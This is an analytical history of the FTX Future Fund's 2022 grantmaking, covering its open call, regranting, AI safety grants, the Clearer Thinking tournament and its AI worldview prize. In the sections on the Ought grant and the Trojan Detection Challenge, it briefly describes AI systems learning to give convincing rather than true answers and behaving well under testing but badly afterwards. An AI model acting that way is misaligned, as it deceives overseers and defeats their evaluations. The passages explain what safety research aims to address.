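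But the evidence is only the staff's impression. They didn't say how many applications they meant or how they recognised the problem. Measuring the change would require comparing an applicant's proposal to the Future Fund with what the same applicant had told other funders, or had written before the fund published its list. The applications were private, and the fund published no such comparison. The staff also saw only the finished text, so they might have judged a project forced when the applicant sincerely believed in the connection, and they would have missed an insincere applicant who told the story well.

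One of the staff's most common complaints was that proposals were too vague or didn't lead to action. They found a first draft or a prototype much more interesting than an abstract description of a future product. A prototype also takes more effort to make than a description. An applicant with a working forecasting website has at least shown that they can build one, which they couldn't do just by writing that the website will improve government decisions.

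The Future Fund asked for massively scalable projects, but its staff wrote that the call had produced "massive project applications". Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. A single grant of $100 million would have been nearly four times the total for all 69 grants. The staff admired the boldness, but they had wanted projects that started no larger than necessary and could grow enormously after showing signs of success, without becoming much less cost-effective.

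The applicants' mistake was understandable. The fund had set no upper limit, had talked of spending up to $1 billion in a year, and had asked for a dollar figure at full scale, which applicants could easily copy into their budgets. Showing that a project could grow would have required evidence from a small version, which a new organisation with three weeks to apply didn't have. The staff gave one clear example of a scalable project, the Atlas Fellowship, which offers scholarships to promising high-school students, but they had found and funded it outside the open call.

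Beckstead and colleagues thought the published list of ideas had played a major role in shaping Apollo Academic Surveys, which matched the idea "expert polling for everything" and received $250,000 to collect the views of academic experts in many fields and publish them for free. They said the same of Forecasting Our World In Data, a project by the forecasting company Good Judgment, and of "a couple of other cases". That makes about four of the 69 grants, although more were closely related to the list. The staff rated this result "about as expected".

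Both named projects gather judgements from experts or forecasters. This work is useful for many purposes and is not specific to AI safety, so the projects provide little evidence about whether the list changed what alignment researchers proposed.

The staff also wanted to see less "meta" work from effective altruists, meaning projects that support or promote other people's efforts, such as running a community, rather than address a problem directly. Meta projects take more steps to have an impact. Someone who recruits students to look for flaws in AI systems, for example, depends on one of them finding a flaw, whereas a researcher can find one directly.

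For a future call, the staff considered asking applicants to describe more concretely what they would do and to explain how the work would raise the odds that humanity survives or flourishes thousands of years from now.

Levine could say exactly how he would spend his grant, and the fund could check later whether he had hired the students and written the papers. To answer the question about the distant future, however, he would have to defend every step from a theorem to a prevented catastrophe, then argue that people would avoid every other catastrophe for long enough to benefit, and nobody could check most of that. Asking could still be useful, because an applicant who has to write out every step may notice a missing one, and so may the reviewer. But the question would favour people who already knew how longtermists argue. The fund never held another open call, so it did not test these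 effects.

### Whether the call tested for outsiders

The staff had hoped to attract capable people from neighbouring networks, such as technology founders who had read *The Precipice* and needed only a clear explanation and easy funding to start something. Few of them applied. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from people already working in the fund's areas or part of the effective altruism community. The community did better than expected, sending some new and ambitious proposals that didn't repeat what other effective altruist funders had received.

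Locke_USA, a commenter on the June update, doubted that the fund could conclude much from the lack of founders. Someone outside effective altruism, perhaps with a full-time job, had three weeks to hear about the call, understand what the fund cared about and develop a coherent project. If that was too little time, the deadline explained the low number of outsiders. Minh Nguyen replied that he had links to the movement and followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, but had heard of the fund only in mid-April, through a chance retweet.

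This objection is strong because the fund had promised decisive tests, which should separate the possible reasons for failure. The open call couldn't show whether the problem was a shortage of willing founders or a shortage of time or publicity. It did show that people inside the movement could respond at short notice, as one would expect, because they already knew the arguments and had often thought about projects for years.

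Rhys Lindmark wrote the post *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* four days before the deadline, while his organisation, Roote, was preparing its application. As part of that work, he tried to find out how important the fund was to longtermism. He concluded that it was very important and urged his readers to apply too. The post covers the fund's size and priorities but doesn't include how he described Roote's own impact.

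Another applicant, Darmani, had a project under way and had entered a broader version of it in the ideas competition. He asked when he would hear about the idea, reasoning that if the staff disliked it, they wouldn't like the project either. Applicants could thus use the competition to learn with little effort what the fund wanted, but its results came too late to help many of them.

### Rejections without reasons

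Most applicants heard back within about two weeks, and roughly 12% waited longer. Several reported that the fund's emails had bounced or gone to spam. One person who submitted two proposals received a single rejection that didn't say which proposal it was for.

The lack of explanations caused more argument than the delays did. Tee, who advised leaders of effective altruist projects, commented on Beckstead's May post that many of them struggled to understand how funders judged merit. When the fund rejected an established group or gave it much less than it had asked for, the group's other supporters wanted to know what was wrong with it, and its leaders couldn't tell them.

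Beckstead replied that giving good feedback to everyone who wanted it would take a lot of time, and that a few angry recipients might attack the fund on Twitter or threaten to sue. Bankman-Fried agreed. Ferenc Huszár, another commenter, found this hard to reconcile with the fund's ambitions. He argued that if the staff understood thousands of proposals well enough to distribute $100 million or more, they should be able to write at least a line about each.

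Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours defended the fund. He would rather have a 20% chance of a grant with no feedback than a 10% chance with it, and he thought the time spent on explanations could halve the number of grants. But other people in the discussion wanted feedback that would take far less time than he had in mind. Khorton proposed a few standard replies, such as one for projects outside the fund's scope and one for projects whose theory of change the reviewers found unconvincing. John Maxwell had worked at TripleByte, a company that interviewed programmers. Interviewers there ticked boxes and a system assembled an email from prepared paragraphs, which took about 30 seconds per candidate. Wiblin accepted that a reason chosen from a list would probably be fine.

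Charles He warned that applicants would learn the categories and write for them. Maxwell replied that people who hear nothing make up their own theories of why they failed, and that most of the theories he had heard from rejected effective altruists were very cynical. He argued that a standard reply only had to be more accurate than those theories.

Although the fund had rejected his application, Peter Elam praised it for offering a lot of money with little red tape, rewarding ambition and answering quickly. He thought its greatest effect might be to persuade other large funders to simplify their applications.

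### The argument over fast money

While applicants waited for answers, EA Forum members were arguing about how easy money affected people's beliefs. George Rosenfeld began the best-known discussion on 12 April with *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022). He thought most of the new spending was probably worthwhile. But joining effective altruism had once meant giving up money and friends, he argued, so the people who joined had usually thought hard about it. He worried that a student in 2022, who could get paid work, flights and free dinners for running a longtermist group, had little reason to look for flaws in longtermism.

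Rosenfeld had spoken to several organisers who weren't convinced by longtermism but pursued its funding anyway. He had also heard people discuss, perhaps as a joke, whether to pretend to be effective altruists for a free trip. He considered longtermism especially vulnerable, because it had the most money, the most complicated philosophy and the weakest feedback on whether its projects worked.

Some readers thought that too much thrift could also do harm. The commenter evhub recalled that, as a newcomer, he had taken the movement less seriously because it refused to spend money even when its own reasoning favoured doing so. Benjamin Todd replied that frugality had been a signal of altruism that was hard to fake, and that the movement now needed another. He suggested giving away at least 10% of one's income, or concentrating intensely on the most important problem. Such concentration is much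 easier to fake in an application than a donation is, especially when the funder has already named the problem.

A forum member called CitizenTen made the accusation more bluntly in *the vultures are circling*. According to the post, people online were telling each other that they only had to "pretend to care about x" to get a grant, and some had set up chat groups to discuss how to beat the selection process. CitizenTen expected applicants to become very good at showing funders what they thought funders wanted to see. When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen conceded that it was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to", that the behaviour was not yet common, and that sincere applicants still far outnumbered the others. CitizenTen also advised against making grants less risky or testing applicants' loyalty to the movement.

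Ben Kuhn predicted something worse in *The biggest risk of free-spending EA is not optics or epistemics*, that opportunists would take a growing share of the movement's money. Losing half of it to them would only halve the movement's effect, he reasoned, which is a modest loss when the best projects do many times more good than ordinary ones. But he expected their share to keep growing, because people who care only about money and power tend to be better at getting them. He thought opportunists also prefer to work with people who won't expose them and distort the information that others need to catch them, which honest people find unpleasant, so they leave. Kuhn based this on an analogy with large companies, where he thought managers who put their own careers first are more likely to be promoted. His evidence for that was the book *Moral Mazes*, conversations and a friend's story about a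 former employer.

Kuhn's best evidence was a person who had received a lot of money from one or more very large donors and admitted that the case for impact, by the donors' own values, was "tenuous at best". Kuhn still expected the work to do a great deal of good if it succeeded, so the example shows that a project with a weak case for impact could get funded, but it doesn't show that the money was wasted. He didn't say whether the Future Fund was among the donors.

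A commenter replied that saying the right things might win a group a first small grant, but that it would have to produce results to get more. Many committed effective altruists had been unable to get money from FTX or other large funders. Another commenter thought the danger was less dramatic than the one Kuhn described. Out of ten sincere people, the one best at winning over others might end up with the most influence, and funders would undervalue talented people who were bad at it. This seems the most likely way for impact stories to distort a process like the open call, because it doesn't require anyone to lie.

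On 10 May, Beckstead responded to the charge that the fund approved grants carelessly. He said that for a typical grant, a staff member or outside recommender proposed it, a staff member checked it for warning signs, experts reviewed it where needed, another staff member endorsed it, and someone gave independent final approval. These checks would catch a harmful project more easily than one with exaggerated claims. Beckstead added that the FTX Foundation had paid for little of the community spending that people were complaining about. That weakens much of Rosenfeld's and CitizenTen's evidence about the Future Fund, since free trips for students were separate from the open call.

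In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill called for "judicious ambition". He wanted people to take spending seriously and avoid extravagance, but thought the movement could fail just as badly by doing too little, and that such failure was harder to see. He recognised that telling people to make big plans and then refusing to pay for them would cause resentment. He cited the fund's rejection of over 95% of applications in the open call as evidence that the standard was still high.

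Linch explained that the figure should have reassured readers less than it did, because a rejection rate depends on who applies, and a funder can raise it by advertising to unsuitable people. A Walmart in Washington reportedly rejected 97.4% of its job applicants in 2014. Most applications to the Future Fund weren't focused on its goals at all. Applicants who understood what it wanted succeeded much more often, and they were the people whose sincerity the critics doubted.

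The complaint continued after the spring, and on 30 September Klee (2022), in *The FTX Future Fund needs to slow its charitable spending way down*, asked the fund to cut its giving drastically until it knew better how to spend wisely. He admired its aims, but thought that joining effective altruism had become a great way to get a large pot of money. One of his examples was a tournament, paid for by the fund, in which people could win up to $13,000 for predicting which projects an organisation called Clearer Thinking would support, a task that required learning what a grantmaker liked.

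## Regranting and the fund's AI grants, April to November 2022

Alongside the open call, the Future Fund gave budgets to people outside its staff and let them look for projects themselves. By mid-June, these regrantors had made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants, most of them small. By then, the staff were more excited about regranting than about any other funding model they had tried.

### How regranting worked

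On its launch day, the FTX Future Fund announced its regranting programme, which it had already invited 21 people to test. Anyone else could ask to join by recommending a grant and filling in a short form. In early April, the fund expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors and more than 50 grant recommenders. It set aside over $100 million for them to use in about six months, nearly four times what it gave away through its open call.

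Regrantors had budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, with more near the bottom of that range than the top. Recommenders had no budget but could suggest grants on a simplified form, and the staff gave the recommenders' judgement some weight. The fund wanted to try both versions and assigned people to them partly at random, which also helped to prevent quarrels about who had been chosen.

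In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, leopold (Leopold Aschenbrenner's forum name) and Beckstead (2022) described the ideal regrantor as someone who knew a field well, judged people well and would take the initiative to get things started. They preferred regrantors who didn't already have easy access to money, and expected that many of the effective altruists they most admired would not get a budget.

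A regrantor found a person or project, agreed on a plan and an amount, and sent the fund a recommendation. The staff then checked for possible harm, conflicts of interest, bad effects on the community and breaches of charity rules. Unless they found a problem, they approved the grant, usually within 72 hours, and the fund sent the money. They were less willing to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist funders already supported, because they wanted regrantors to find new opportunities.

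The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed a project that the regrantor had funded first. For example, a regrantor who gave $40,000 to a new group that tests language models for deception would earn more if the fund's staff approved the group's request for $400,000 a year later.

This gave regrantors a good reason to care about what happened after the first grant, but it also rewarded them for guessing what the staff would like. A regrantor who backed a good project with a theory of impact that the staff rejected would not receive that part of the pay. The fund could also increase the budgets of regrantors whose work it wanted to see more of, which made its approval even more valuable.

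### From a written form to a conversation

Applicants to the open call explained their expected impact once, often to a reviewer who had never met them, and most of those who were rejected never learned why. Regrantors could ask applicants questions. For example, a physics graduate who wanted three months' salary to move into alignment research would have had to argue on the form that three months of study would lower the risk of catastrophe. A regrantor who had once supervised her would already know whether she finished what she started. He could ask which problem she would work on first and what she would do without the money, and she could improve the plan before anyone decided.

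The regrantor then needed the fund's approval, which was much easier to get than in the open call because the staff screened mainly for harm. A grant could therefore go through even if nobody except the regrantor had tested its theory of impact. The regrantor's judgement was valuable because it drew on private knowledge of the applicant, but this also made it hard for anyone else to check.

Regrantors sometimes approached potential grantees first. Beckstead and colleagues described a regrantor who read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours. Leach, whose offer from a law firm would soon expire, took a biosecurity position at Johns Hopkins University instead.

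The effect of this grant is unusually easy to see because everyone knew what Leach would probably have done without it. A written application would not have made it any clearer whether the biosecurity work made a catastrophe less likely. But it would have required Leach to make a case for the work's impact to a stranger, and Leach might never have applied.

Regrantors often knew the people they funded. A commenter on the announcement who made independent alignment grants as A_donor had found several of their most promising grants through personal connections and worried that the fund would forbid this. A_donor suggested marking such grants clearly and staking more of the regrantor's reputation on them. Aschenbrenner replied that regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict of interest, though the staff might still reject the grant. He thought a diverse network was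 part of what made a regrantor effective.

### What regrantors had done by mid-June

By mid-June, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Of these, 110 were under $50,000 and together came to about $2 million. The eleven largest, of at least $500,000 each, came to $23 million, about three-quarters of the total.

More than half of the regrantors hadn't made a grant yet, while a few very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more. So although the programme had over 100 regrantors, it depended on the judgement of far fewer, at least in its first months.

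Beckstead and colleagues thought that about 80% of the money had gone to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. The staff also said they wouldn't have known about most of the regrants by default, so regrantors seem mostly to have found projects that the staff would have liked but had not seen.

The 80% figure is weak evidence about the smaller grants. Eighty percent of $31 million is about $25 million, only slightly more than the eleven largest grants received. If the staff would have been happy with all eleven, they could have had doubts about most of the money in the other 157 grants and still reached 80%. MacAskill had hoped that regranting would spread decisions among people with different views, and this is most likely to have happened in the small grants.

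Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, even though much of that time went into setting it up. Dominik Peters, a reader of the June update, asked whether the staff had counted regrantors' hours in their related estimate that their other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison would be difficult either way, since the open call had also taken a lot of applicants' time. Regranting moved some of the fund's work to people outside the staff, so part of the saving may come from counting only staff hours.

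The staff were most confident that regrantors had found good projects. They were less sure about new organisations and people new to the field. The founders had impressive records, but had done too little of their new work for anyone to judge it. Some regrantors said the role had changed how they thought, including one who had become "much less complacent" and now asked how to make a missing project happen. The staff chose these comments for a progress report, so they probably show the programme at its best.

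### Where the AI money went

Despite the importance the staff attached to AI, only about $20 million of the $132 million the fund had committed by mid-June was for AI. Effective altruism received $34 million, and biological risks and recovery from catastrophe received $30 million.

| Source of grants | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money | AI share of money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
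| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M | about 35% |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M | about 19% |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M | about 7% |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M | about 15% |

The published amounts are rounded, so the columns don't add up exactly. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with about $600,000 for all other grants. These averages fit MacAskill's prediction in May that few organisations working on AI risk could make good use of very large sums. The staff made their largest grants outside AI, including $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes longtermist grants itself, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. They also invested $10 million in HelixNano, a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine. Regrantors could spend more of their money on AI because they knew individuals who needed only a few months' salary.

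Some grants outside the AI category probably helped AI safety too. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, received $2 million to run an office and the LessWrong forum, where many alignment researchers publish.

The largest AI regrant was $5 million to Ought, a research organisation, for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. It made up nearly half of all the AI money from regrantors. Ought hoped to have an impact by changing how people supervise AI. If developers train a system by rewarding answers that look good, it may learn to produce convincing answers instead of true ones. Ought wanted people to supervise the process the system uses to reach its answers. For example, if a user asks whether a drug works, the system should find the studies, extract the results and combine them in separate steps that a person can check.

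Step-by-step supervision would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if it worked on much harder tasks than reading papers, and if the developers of the most powerful systems adopted it even if training on final answers gave better performance. Elicit could partly test the first condition, but its success with researchers would be little evidence about the second. Elicit became a separate company in 2023, so the grant helped build a lasting product. That is some evidence that the product was useful, but not that it made powerful AI safer.

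ML Safety Scholars received up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer programme in which up to 100 students would learn about machine learning and AI safety. That is about $4,900 per student if every place was filled. If one student in twenty went on to do safety research because of the course, each additional researcher would have cost about $98,000. Organisers can count the graduates who enter the field, but it is much harder to know how many would have entered it anyway.

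Regrantors also made more than 20 grants of between $3,000 and $20,000 for university students to spend the summer on research or study, mostly in AI safety. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for three months of AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for four months of salary and computing costs. Someone who tries research on a short grant and dislikes it loses only a few months. But some grantees had planned a career change around the money, which left them exposed if the fund failed. Open Philanthropy later gave a total of $753,162 to support the career plans of individual grantees hurt by the fund's collapse.

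**The survey of AI experts.** AI Impacts, a research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers when AI would exceed human performance. It published the results in August 2022. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 5%. A funder could confirm that the survey was finished on time and its results made public. To reduce risk, the survey also had to persuade someone to act differently, and a funder couldn't tell from the results whether it had.

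**Prizes at machine learning conferences.** Regrantors paid for several competitions meant to interest mainstream researchers in safety:

- The Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received $50,000. A trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a network behave normally until it meets a particular trigger. Contestants had to work out which networks contained one.
- A workshop at ECCV, a conference on computer vision, received $30,000 for three papers on making systems robust to deliberately altered inputs. The judges would favour papers more relevant to long-term dangers.
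- A NeurIPS contest received $155,000 for work on training AI to carry out tasks in the game Minecraft using human feedback.
- The Inverse Scaling Prize received $250,000 to find tasks that language models do worse as they get larger. Such tasks might reveal problems that developers can't solve just by building bigger models.

The trojan contest shows how much a checkable result can differ from the danger that motivates it. Organisers can plant the triggers themselves and score every entry exactly, but longtermists worry about a system that learns on its own to behave well during testing and badly afterwards. A method that finds planted triggers might also find that kind of deception, or it might rely on traces that only planting leaves behind. Still, for $50,000, the contest could at least attract researchers who had never thought about the problem.

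The open call's AI money went mostly to academics, including Lionel Levine at Cornell. The open call probably also provided $800,000 for Anca Dragan and $600,000 for Sergey Levine, both at the University of California, Berkeley, since the staff had made only one AI grant of their own.

Gabriel Recchia at the University of Cambridge received $380,000 to train language models to point out flaws in other models' arguments, then measure whether this helped non-experts judge the arguments correctly. The project had a particularly clear test, because its theory of impact would visibly fail at an early step if the critiques didn't help.

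Beckstead and colleagues didn't say who received the one staff-led AI grant, which was worth $5 million, a quarter of all the AI money. The grants the fund had made public by late July included no staff-led AI grant of that size. The recipient may have been the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to the centre in 2022, but the amounts differ and no public source connects that money to the grant.

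The fund's AI total had probably risen to about $32 million by August. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* later listed $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. Kahn (2022) reported in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* that the fund had pledged $160 million across all causes by the time FTX collapsed in November. That was only $28 million more than in mid-June, when the staff already expected to approve another $25 million soon. If Kahn's figure was up to date, the fund made few other new commitments after its first few months.

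### The dispute over regrantors' names

The fund kept the names of its regrantors private. It described many of the grants on its website without naming who had recommended them. In July, an EA Forum member called quinn asked for a list of regrantors arranged by subject, so that someone with a project on, say, epistemic institutions could email the right people.

Jeff Kaufman guessed that regrantors on a public list would be overwhelmed with requests. He pointed out that the programme was meant to let people use their local knowledge, not to appoint more grantmakers to read applications. Ryan Carey thought that a public list would make the system "very gameable" and help someone with a harmful project find the one regrantor willing to fund it. The more regrantors who can approve grants independently, the more likely it is that one of them will fund such a project by mistake.

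Another commenter, Gavin, imagined an applicant reading a regrantor's entire blog to design a project the regrantor couldn't resist. Gavin also worried about flattery. In a community where people mix work and friendship, a known regrantor would have to wonder whether every new acquaintance wanted money. One former grantmaker had told Gavin they had quit partly because of flattery. Linch wasn't sure this was any worse than the flattery of people who can offer jobs, advice or prestige. Gavin replied that it probably was, because listening to applicants is explicitly a grantmaker's job.

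Gavin accepted that privacy also had drawbacks. It could encourage nepotism and weaken accountability, and it gave people a reason to socialise in the San Francisco Bay Area in the hope of meeting someone with a budget. Disclosure to the staff offered some protection against nepotism, but readers couldn't check whether a regrantor had funded a friend or the staff had been right to allow it.

Gavin thought the risks of privacy were smaller, but noted that the open call had previously balanced them by giving strangers a way to apply. The fund had since closed the open call and the public forms for recommending a grant or expressing interest, so strangers had no form to fill in and no named person to contact. They could still approach other funders, and Linch encouraged people who wanted to train in AI safety to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund.

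This is a stronger objection to the fund's overall arrangements than to anonymity itself. The staff wanted regranting to reach people they didn't know. It did, but only people whom regrantors knew or happened to notice. In October, Carson Jones asked in a comment on the original announcement whether it was appropriate to seek out regrantors at all, and suspected from their anonymity that it wasn't.

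As a compromise, Gavin suggested that regrantors anonymously publish posts explaining what they wanted to fund, each with an application form attached. Strangers could then apply without knowing whom to flatter. They could still tailor their applications to what a post asked for, as applicants to the open call had done, but many posts would at least give them more theories of what to fund to choose from. Manifund, a later regranting programme that credited the Future Fund with pioneering the model, let people apply openly through its website.

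### Could chance reveal which grants were good?

Parker Whitfill, who had also suggested comparing open-call projects just above and below the funding line, wrote that the fund's partly random choice of regrantors resembled the random assignment of judges in court cases. If strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants, economists can attribute later differences between the defendants to the judges' decisions. Whitfill hoped the fund could learn in the same way whether certain kinds of grantmakers, such as those who prefer to give larger amounts, make better grants.

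But courts assign defendants to judges by chance, whereas regrantors found their own grantees. A regrantor who prefers large grants may also know more experienced researchers, whose success would then make large grants look better than they are. The fund could still have tested whether people achieve more as regrantors, with a budget, than as recommenders without one, provided it compared only people who had been randomly assigned to the two roles.

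Even that comparison would have been difficult, because over half of the regrantors had made no grants by June and a single $5 million grant accounted for about a sixth of the money. The outcome of one project with a grant that large could make its regrantor's group look much better or worse.

Whitfill's simplest proposal was to approve some grants at random. For example, if the staff were unsure about 40 recommendations to pay people to train in AI safety, they could draw lots to fund 20, then count how many people from each group work in the field three years later. If 12 of the funded people and 9 of the others did, the grants probably helped a little, though with groups this small the difference could easily be luck. This method would measure the effect of the money, which a grantee's ordinary progress report can't do.

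It would still measure only the early steps of a theory of impact. The fund would also have had to refuse some people it was willing to support and break its promise to approve regrantors' choices unless it saw a problem. The staff planned to review the quality of the grants more systematically after the trial ended in the autumn, and they were developing a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness.

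### The Clearer Thinking tournament

The fund also tried regranting through organisations. Longview was the largest example. Clearer Thinking, which makes free online tools to help people reason and make decisions, ran a more public programme. In its launch post, Clearer Thinking (2022) invited anyone with a project that might improve the future to apply by 15 July, so for a few weeks people the Future Fund didn't know had another way to seek its money. Clearer Thinking planned to make around 20 grants of between $10,000 and $500,000, and the first application form took about 20 minutes.

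Clearer Thinking received more than 630 applications and explained how it chose among them. Two reviewers who didn't know the applicant scored each project on its value to the world if it succeeded, the quality of the plan, the team's ability to carry it out, and its relevance to the Future Fund's interests. They averaged the plan and team scores into a single measure of confidence, multiplied that by the scores for value and relevance, and took the cube root of the product.

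Multiplying scores means that one low score sharply reduces a project's combined score. For example, suppose two projects both score 9 out of 10 for value and 5 for confidence. If one scores 8 for relevance, its combined score is about 7.1. If the other scores 2, its combined score is about 4.5. Relevance to the funder's interests therefore counted as much as value to the world, and applicants could raise their relevance score by describing the same project differently. Clearer Thinking also adjusted for generally harsh or generous reviewers by measuring each score against that reviewer's own average and spread.

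The organisers voted on the top 58 projects without seeing one another's votes, and chose 37 finalists. Of these, 28 agreed to put part of their application on Manifold Markets, a prediction website where forecasters could bet play money on which projects Clearer Thinking would choose. Clearer Thinking expected to fund about half.

One finalist wanted to study AI systems with something like emotions. In the application, quoted in Clearer Thinking's *Will we fund "Brain-inspired AGI"?*, the finalist argued that such systems would create unusual safety problems that few people understood, and that funding the project would increase awareness of them. The argument closely follows the pattern of the Future Fund's own project ideas. It does not specify who would become more aware or what they would do about it.

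The tournament had $13,000 in prizes. The 20 most profitable forecasters shared $10,000, with $3,000 for first place. Another twelve prizes of $250 went to the arguments or pieces of information that most changed the organisers' minds. Each person could win at most three of these, so nobody could win more than $3,750 in total. Klee had complained that people could win $13,000 for predicting a grantmaker's choices, but that was the total for all the prizes.

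Klee's broader complaint was fair for the forecasting prizes, which rewarded people for predicting what Clearer Thinking would fund. Even perfect forecasts would have shown only that the forecasters understood its taste. The organisers could also see the odds while they were still deciding, so high odds could have made a project seem more promising and therefore more likely to be funded. To find out whether forecasters can recognise good projects, the organisers would have had to ask about later results, such as whether a team would publish its planned research within two years.

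The prizes for arguments were a better idea. They paid outsiders to find errors in the case for a project's impact before the money went out, while the applicant could still respond and the organisers could still change their minds. The prizes also gave experts a reason to report that someone had already tried a project and failed, and the organisers accepted private information by email. Neither the open call nor ordinary regranting included anything similar.

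Clearer Thinking later described seven of its chosen projects that had taught its team something surprising. None was about AI. They included research on the global danger from huge volcanic eruptions, a cheap test for vitamin B12 deficiency, and a plan to help governments step back from nuclear war. The fund's staff had resigned by then, and the team thanked the Future Fund for wanting to make the grants possible. The volcano researchers, Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani, confirmed that their money had not arrived before FTX collapsed.

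## The AI worldview prize of September 2022 and the contest that replaced it

On 23 September 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that changed its beliefs about AI. This was its first test of very large prizes. The fund also published the probabilities behind its AI grants, which gave people who disagreed specific numbers to dispute.

The staff thought that others had examined these judgements far too little. Beckstead wrote that AI might be "a misguided sideshow", might deserve even more of the fund's money, or might matter for reasons the fund was overlooking. The staff strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and finding out could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted to test the common complaint that experts could easily explain what was wrong with worries about AI but couldn't be bothered.

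### The propositions and the prizes

The fund chose three propositions and gave Beckstead's own probability for each. His colleagues and the donors did not necessarily share his numbers.

| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
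| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by its effects. It asked entrants to imagine a world where computer programs can do any job a person can for $25 an hour or less, and AI managers and workers run entire companies. AI systems would count as AGI if they transformed the world about as much as that would, even if they couldn't do literally every job. AI that wiped out humanity would also count, even if economic output never rose. When a reader asked about a person who used AI to design a deadly virus, Beckstead replied that this would not count, but an AI that formed the plan and released the virus by itself probably would.

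The fund also offered smaller prizes. An analysis good enough to become the standard reference on one of the questions would win $200,000, as would the standard critique of the fund's position. Three entries would get at least $50,000 each for informing the fund's overall view, and three to ten more would get $15,000 each. The fund would therefore pay out at least $195,000 even if nobody won a larger prize. Entrants had until 23 December, and only work published after the announcement was eligible.

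### Where Beckstead's numbers came from

The 15% was close to a figure implied by the estimates of Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. His report divided the argument for an AI catastrophe into premises, gave each one a probability, and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised that to more than 10%. As one commenter on the prize noted, Carlsmith also gave AGI a 65% chance of arriving by 2070. Dividing by 65% gives the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, about 8% on the first estimate and more than 15% on the second. Beckstead found the individual probabilities reasonable and the final figure "perhaps somewhat low".

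Beckstead reached his 20% probability of AGI by 2043 by blending several rough models. He had long believed that computers would eventually do whatever brains can do. He also relied on a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which estimated the chance of AGI before considering any detailed model of how people might build it. Davidson's central estimate was 8% by 2036. Beckstead then assigned more probability to the next few decades because he expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving during that time but was less sure they would afterward.

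He was extremely uncertain about how much computing power AGI would need. His estimates ranged from the amount a human brain uses to a few powers of ten below what evolution used to produce brains, and he treated each tenfold step in that range as equally likely. Recent progress in deep learning had impressed him enough that he couldn't rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such an early date had moved him far from his other models.

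Beckstead described the result as a curve with about twice as much probability per year in 2022 as in 2100. This is consistent with the other figures, since a yearly chance of AGI that falls in a straight line from about 1% to about 0.5% adds up to 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The same line gives roughly 41% by 2070. Multiplying that by 15% puts the overall chance of a catastrophe from AGI developed by 2070 at about 6%.

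He meant these numbers as fair betting odds, so at 20% he would have been about equally willing to bet on either side at four to one. He did not claim that statistics or a published model supported the numbers.

### How strong a winning argument had to be

Odds measure an argument's strength better than percentage points do. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, and 35% means odds of 35 to 65, which are about three times as high. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, an entrant needed evidence about three times as likely to appear if AGI would lead to catastrophe as if it would not to raise the probability from 15% to 35%.

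| Starting point | New probability | Change in the odds | Prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% for catastrophe, given AGI | 35% | multiplied by 3.1 | $500,000 |
| | 75% | multiplied by 17 | $1.5 million |
| | 7% | divided by 2.3 | $500,000 |
| | 3% | divided by 5.7 | $1.5 million |
| 20% for AGI by 2043 | 45% | multiplied by 3.3 | $500,000 |
| | 75% | multiplied by 12 | $1.5 million |
| | 10% | divided by 2.3 | $500,000 |
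| | 3% | divided by 8.1 | $1.5 million |
| 60% for AGI by 2100 | 30% | divided by 3.5 | $500,000 |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would move someone from 50% to 75%. That is a large shift for one essay, but a new and important fact could produce it. A ratio of 17 would move the same person to 94%, which is closer to settling the question.

The top prize for lowering Beckstead's estimate of the risk of catastrophe was much easier to win than the top prize for raising it. Lowering it far enough took an argument with a likelihood ratio of about 6, while raising it far enough took one of 17. Beckstead should also have expected the top prize for raising his estimate to go unclaimed. If his 15% was sound, the probability-weighted average of the estimates he might later hold also had to be 15%, so the chance that he would end up at 75% or above was at most one in five.

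### What the prize told researchers about impact

Applicants for AI safety grants usually had to explain how their research would make a catastrophe less likely. The prize showed how much of that explanation depended on numbers applicants couldn't control. Suppose a grant removes one thousandth of the total risk from AGI. It does five times as much good if the chance of catastrophe given AGI is 35% as it does if the chance is 7%, even though the research is the same.

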